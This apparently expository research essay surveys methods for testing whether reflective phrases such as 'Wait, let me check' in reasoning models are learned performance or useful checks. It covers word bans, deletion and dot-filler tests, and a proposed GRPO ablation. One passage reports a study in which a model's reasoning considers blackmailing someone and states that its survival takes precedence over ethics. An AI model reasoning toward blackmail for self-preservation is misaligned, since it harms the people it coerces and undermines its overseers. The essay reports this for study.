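Comparing a model with its base model can show that a style became more common during training, but not which part of training caused it. To find the cause, one has to retrain the model with a single term in the objective changed. A good ablation starts every run from the same base model, uses the same data in the same order and the same random seeds, and then counts how often the style appears per 1,000 tokens.

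Liu and colleagues' comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO is the closest published example. However, it changed two terms at once, and it reported accuracy and length but not how often each model reflected.

Researchers should compare the runs at equal accuracy. If a model learns faster under one objective, it will be further along at step 500 than the other model, and a difference in style may reflect only that progress. To avoid this, they can save each model regularly and compare the first version of each that reaches a fixed accuracy.

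Matching length is less straightforward. Responses of 3,000 tokens may contain more rechecks per 1,000 tokens than responses of 500, whatever the objective, so one would compare responses within the same length bands, as in the study of length penalties. But if the objective lengthened the responses by adding rechecks, matching would hide part of the effect. It is best to report the rates with and without matching, since the matched rate shows whether the text became denser in rechecks and the unmatched rate shows how much rechecking the objective produced overall.

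Changing the divisor also changes the size of the updates, so Dr. GRPO's constant should be set to give updates about as large as GRPO's at the start of training.

Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 are a poor choice for this kind of test. They learned to write "wait" by imitating R1's text, so they already have the style before an experimenter applies any reinforcement learning.

### Why correlations mislead about function

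One test, though probably not a sufficient one, is to compare the accuracy of responses with and without the style. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 R1-Zero responses to each question that had drawn some self-reflection. On nearly half of these questions, the responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation used twice as many words like "wait" and "however" in its wrong responses as in its right ones.

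Neither comparison shows that reflection is useless. A model may reflect more when an attempt is going badly, and wrong responses are also longer, which leaves more room for reflective words. To learn what the style does, one has to change it and measure the effect.

### Banning the words

An easy intervention is to stop the model from writing certain words. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, did this by giving the words an extremely low score each time the model chose its next token. They collected the words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. These are the results for three models trained with reinforcement learning, with accuracy followed by average tokens:

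| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5%; 7,542 → 5,267 | 73.3% → 71.3%; 14,142 → 11,907 | 66.7% → 68.0%; 15,240 → 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0%; 6,366 → 4,524 | 70.0% → 69.3%; 15,161 → 11,185 | 59.3% → 62.7%; 16,257 → 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7%; 6,424 → 5,560 | 81.3% → 83.3%; 12,720 → 10,732 | 66.7% → 64.4%; 14,987 → 12,930 |

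Responses became 13% to 31% shorter, with no consistent loss of accuracy. Each AIME score comes from five runs of 30 problems, so even the largest change there is about five answers in 150. The ban did more harm to Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a smaller model that reads images. On a difficult set of visual problems, its responses shrank by 60% and its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%.

Ding and colleagues banned a similar list in their R1 distillation. Accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed at any of its five difficulty levels, and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. The share of failures they attribute to excessive reflection and running out of tokens fell from 86% to 37%. If accuracy stayed the same, other kinds of failure must have become more common, rising from 14% of failures to 63%. The ban may therefore have corrected some responses by letting them finish and made others wrong by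 removing a check they needed. A higher token limit would help separate these effects.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, got the opposite result. They estimated how much the activations at each token reveal about the right answer, and found sudden peaks at no more than 5% of tokens. The peaks were mostly at words like "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". Banning these words significantly lowered accuracy, while banning the same number of randomly chosen tokens had little effect.

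The studies banned different words, which probably explains part of the conflict. "So" and "Therefore" introduce the next step of a derivation, whereas "wait" and "hmm" usually interrupt one. The models may matter too, since Qian and colleagues worked mainly with distilled models. Wang and colleagues found that distilled Qwen3 models lost more accuracy than Qwen3-32B as problems got harder, with drops of more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. They attribute this to distillation, but the distilled models were also smaller, at 4 to 14 billion parameters, which could explain the difference.

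The random control that Qian and colleagues added is important because any ban forces a model to write less familiar text. Wang and colleagues' list included "but", "now", "other" and "any", which have many uses besides reflection. A fair control would ban words that the model normally uses as often as those on the main list. Banning 20 words that it almost never writes would have no effect, so the comparison couldn't show what role the 20 words on the main list play.

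A sudden ban also makes a model write in a way it was never trained to, so a drop in accuracy might disappear after some training. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem for the chain of thought as a whole by training models without written reasoning. Ding and colleagues did something similar for single words, generating some training rollouts as usual and others with the words banned so that training could compare the two. They report 6% to 20% fewer tokens and better accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

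### Deleting text and replacing it with dots

An experimenter can delete every passage in a given style from a finished response, have the model answer from what is left, and compare the result with deleting equally long passages at random. Without the random deletion, the experimenter can't tell whether the model did worse because it lost a useful check or because any gap would have hurt its answer.

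Replacing a model's reasoning with dots separates the effect of its content from that of the extra computation. Each additional token lets the model compute more before it answers, so even meaningless text could help. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by replacing the whole chain of thought with strings of dots, ranging from no dots to the length of the longest reasoning for that question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of their eight tasks and fell slightly on two.

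*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that dots can help a model that has learned to use them. Small transformers trained on artificial problems couldn't solve them when answering immediately, but could with dots in place of reasoning. Although learning this took specific, dense supervision, it means that Lanham and colleagues' result can't rule out hidden computation by some other model during its filler.

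To test whether a recheck matters, one can compare accuracy across three versions of the same response, with the recheck intact, deleted, or replaced by dots. If accuracy falls when the recheck is deleted but not when dots replace it, the model was using the extra computation. If accuracy falls in both cases, the words mattered. If it falls in neither, that recheck contributed nothing to the answer.

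### How much does a single step matter?

A finer method measures the effect of one step at a time. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly change the numbers in a step and force an immediate answer. They do this once with the earlier text intact and once with the numbers in the earlier text changed as well. Their True-Thinking Score averages the two effects:

$$\text{TTS}=\tfrac12\Big(\big|p_{11}-p_{10}\big|+\big|p_{01}-p_{00}\big|\Big)$$

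Each *p* is the probability that the model gives its original final answer. The first subscript is 1 if the earlier text is intact and 0 if its numbers have changed, and the second is set the same way for the step.

Suppose the model's last step in the triangle problem, where the perimeter is 30, is a recheck. When all the steps are intact, the probability of answering 30 is 0.95. Changing only the recheck lowers it to 0.94, because the earlier steps still lead to 30. When the earlier numbers are changed, the probability is 0.60 if the recheck is intact and 0.10 if it is changed too. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.50)/2 = 0.255. Testing the recheck only with the earlier steps intact would have made it look useless, although it can correct the answer when an earlier step is wrong.

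Zhao and colleagues call steps with a score of 0.005 or less "decorative". They made up nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps on MATH problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most were intermediate calculations, so low scores aren't limited to "wait" and "let me check". Small effects can also add up, since a hundred steps that each shift the probability by 0.005 could together shift it by 0.5.

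Deleting many steps at once addresses that worry. For Nemotron3-Super-120B, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. Zhao and colleagues then trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 responses shortened in this way. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, and its average reasoning length fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 66% is roughly the share that remained.

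Some self-checks contain the right information but score low because the model doesn't use them in reaching its answer. Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which a correct self-check followed altered, incorrect steps and the model still gave the wrong answer. By steering the model's activations at the self-check, they got it to recover the right answer in up to 51% of these cases.

The score is less useful for studying phrases because it depends on changing the numbers in a step, and "Wait, let me check" contains none. It also makes the model answer immediately after the step, so it doesn't measure how a sentence might improve the reasoning that would have followed.

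Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid both limits by letting the model continue. They write 100 continuations that include a given sentence and 100 that begin just before it, and from the second set keep those in which a sentence with a different meaning takes its place. If *p* is the distribution of final answers with the sentence and *p*′ the distribution without it, the sentence's importance is

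$$\sum_a p'(a)\,\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

If 70% of the answers are right with the sentence and 40% without it, and all the wrong answers are the same, the sentence's importance is 0.19. If the sentence makes no difference, its importance is zero.

The two approaches rank sentences differently. Calculations had the largest effect when Bogdan and colleagues forced immediate answers, but planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, mattered more when they let the model continue. A calculation often follows automatically once the model has chosen a plan, so removing it changes little.

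That result doesn't rule out that rechecks are learned performance. It comes mainly from one 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation and 20 responses to ten mathematics problems, each of which the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Bogdan and colleagues also left out everything after the point where more than 98% of the continuations agreed on an answer, so they excluded rechecks of a settled answer.

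### Text the model would never write

A model may ignore an edit to its reasoning because the edit looks out of place. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches* by inserting sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into a model's reasoning, in a scenario where it may decide to blackmail someone. Sentences that they wrote or took from other responses barely changed how often the model blackmailed. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds stopped the blackmail altogether. So if a handwritten "Wait, let me check" has no effect, that is weak evidence that the same sentence has no effect when the model writes it.

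Banning a word from a model's reasoning may not remove the behavior the word signals. When Wang and colleagues banned "wait", Qwen3-32B still discarded an extraneous root and verified its solution in both original equations, but it did so without announcing it or deriving the same algebra five times. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a similar effect. Its method blocks "wait" only where the model gives the word a low probability, and other words can still introduce a check where one is necessary. Banning "wait" therefore tests the role of the word more than the role of checking.

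Macar and colleagues measure how persistently a model restores an idea that has been removed from its reasoning. They resample the reasoning each time the idea returns and count the attempts until it stays away. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail. Removing planning sentences had larger effects. A sentence can therefore sound like the motive for an action but have little influence on it.

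### Checks that matter when something has gone wrong

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, disturbed the reasoning of nine models on problems that all of them had solved. They inserted things like false facts, random characters or the opening of an unrelated chain of thought, then sampled eight continuations. The models usually recovered. Normally about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, but the share rose sharply after a disturbance and returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt that responds to errors in this way isn't a fixed mannerism.

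The same study found that prompting doubt helped much more when the reasoning had gone off course. On logic problems, von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" straight after the disturbance and measured the share of cases in which at least five of the eight continuations were right. That share rose by 20.5 percentage points when the disturbance was an unrelated chain of thought inserted a tenth of the way in, but by only 0.6 points when it was a correct step written by another model.

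Having a language model paraphrase the reasoning so far reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change. It also cut the share of sentences expressing doubt to about 7%. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt supports recovery. But the paraphrase changed the rest of the wording too, so accuracy may have fallen partly because the model being tested had to continue in an unfamiliar style.

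An average over ordinary problems can therefore hide a check's purpose, as in the earlier example where a check changed 4% of answers. The choice of responses can hide it completely. Kang and colleagues built their training sets from responses that ended correctly and stated the right answer more than six times. When they cut these responses short, fewer than 0.5% ended with a different answer. The filter was sensible for their purpose, but a study that used it to test whether checks matter would find that they almost never do.

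### One word for several behaviours

Studies of "reflection" also count different things. Suppose a model states that the perimeter is 30 and then writes "Wait, 5 + 12 + 13 is 30, good." A search for "wait" counts this sentence, but Liu and colleagues' keyword list doesn't. Kang and colleagues count all the text between one candidate answer and the next, whether or not it expresses doubt. Von Recum and colleagues use a classifier that looks for doubt about the preceding reasoning, which might or might not count the sentence.

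These choices can change the result, since "wait" alone made up 37% of the reflective words that Ding and colleagues counted. Any automatic judge needs to be checked against human labels, but agreement shows only that the judge applies its own definition well. Anyone comparing two objectives should fix one definition beforehand and apply it to every run.

### A proposed experiment on "Wait, let me check"

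The studies above test origin or function, but not both on the same training runs. The proposed design below would test both for "Wait, let me check" under GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Its sample sizes are based on assumed rates.

The first step is to define the style, in this case rechecking. A recheck begins when the model, after stating a candidate answer, writes that it will verify that answer, and it ends at the next candidate answer or the end of the reasoning. A passage counts as a recheck only if a keyword search and a language-model judge both identify it as one. Before anyone looks at the results, two people label 400 passages to measure the errors of this procedure.

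To test where a reasoning style comes from, one would train Qwen2.5-1.5B, the base model in Liu and colleagues' experiment, with four objectives: GRPO, GRPO without the division by length, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and Dr. GRPO, which has neither. Each objective would use the same six random seeds, for 24 runs in total. One would then measure the effect of dividing by length by comparing the 12 runs that do so with the 12 that don't.

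If the models write about two rechecks per 1,000 tokens and the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.5. A few pilot runs should replace the assumed 0.4 with a measured value. The run is the right unit for this calculation because rechecks within a response come in clusters. Ding and colleagues found that inserting a single "wait" made another "wait" about 100 times as likely over the next 20 tokens.

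The first checkpoint in each run to reach an agreed accuracy then answers 500 new questions, eight times each. Rechecks in right and wrong answers need separate counts, because the division by length should add rechecks to wrong answers and remove them from right ones, and these changes could cancel out in an overall average.

To test whether openings such as "Wait" affect a model's accuracy, one would find points where the model has just stated a candidate answer and has a 5% to 95% probability of writing such an opening next. From each point, the model writes one continuation that begins with such an opening and one that doesn't. The model could plausibly have written either, and the preceding text is identical, so any systematic difference in accuracy comes from the opening.

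The design uses 4,000 of these pairs per objective on easy questions and 4,000 on hard ones, spread over the six runs. A question is easy if the first candidate is right at least 90% of the time, and hard if the first candidate is right 25% to 75% of the time. Drawing two pairs from each of 2,000 questions is better than drawing eight from each of 500, because pairs from the same question tend to agree.

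If only one continuation is right in 5% of pairs, the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. At 10%, which is more likely on hard questions, the margin is about 1 point. A measured difference near zero would then rule out a benefit much larger than 1 point.

Some continuations that begin differently will contain a recheck later. If 40% of them do, a recheck that adds 2 points would appear to add only 1.2. The experimenters should therefore report how often this happens and repeat the comparison with continuations resampled until they contain no recheck. This second comparison is less clean, because it keeps only continuations in which nothing prompted the model to recheck.

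On hard questions, roughly half of the pairs will start from a wrong candidate. The experimenters should analyze these pairs separately, because they show whether rechecks correct the model's own mistakes, without the need to plant errors. In another 1,000 finished responses per objective, the experimenters would delete the recheck, delete an equally long random passage, replace the recheck with dots, or change the numbers in it, and then force the model to answer.

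The following results would support each verdict:

| Rechecks per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy with a recheck | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More with the length division | No benefit above 1 point | Learned performance, taught by the length division |
| More with the length division | Clearly higher | A useful habit, taught by the length division |
| More than the base model, equally under all four objectives | No benefit above 1 point | Learned performance, taught by something the objectives share, such as the correctness reward |
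| No more than the base model | No benefit above 1 point | An inherited mannerism |
| No more than the base model | Clearly higher | An inherited habit that helps |
| Any | Margin of error too wide to tell | No verdict |

A rise that depends on dividing by the standard deviation would similarly suggest that this term is the cause. The result could also differ between easy and hard questions. If rechecking helps only on hard questions, the model has learned something useful but applies it too widely, which is a different fault from learned performance.

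A university group could afford the training. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in 27 hours on eight A100 chips, so 24 such runs would take about 5,200 chip-hours, and the smaller model should need less. But a base model that small may hardly ever recheck its answers. If a pilot confirms this, the experiment would need a larger model.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does. One point is reasonable for competition mathematics. For drug doses, a check that prevents one error in 1,000 could be worth all the tokens it uses, but ruling out a benefit that small would take about 100 times as many pairs. For such uses, testing rechecks on the model's known mistakes is more practical than waiting for enough mistakes to appear in ordinary responses.
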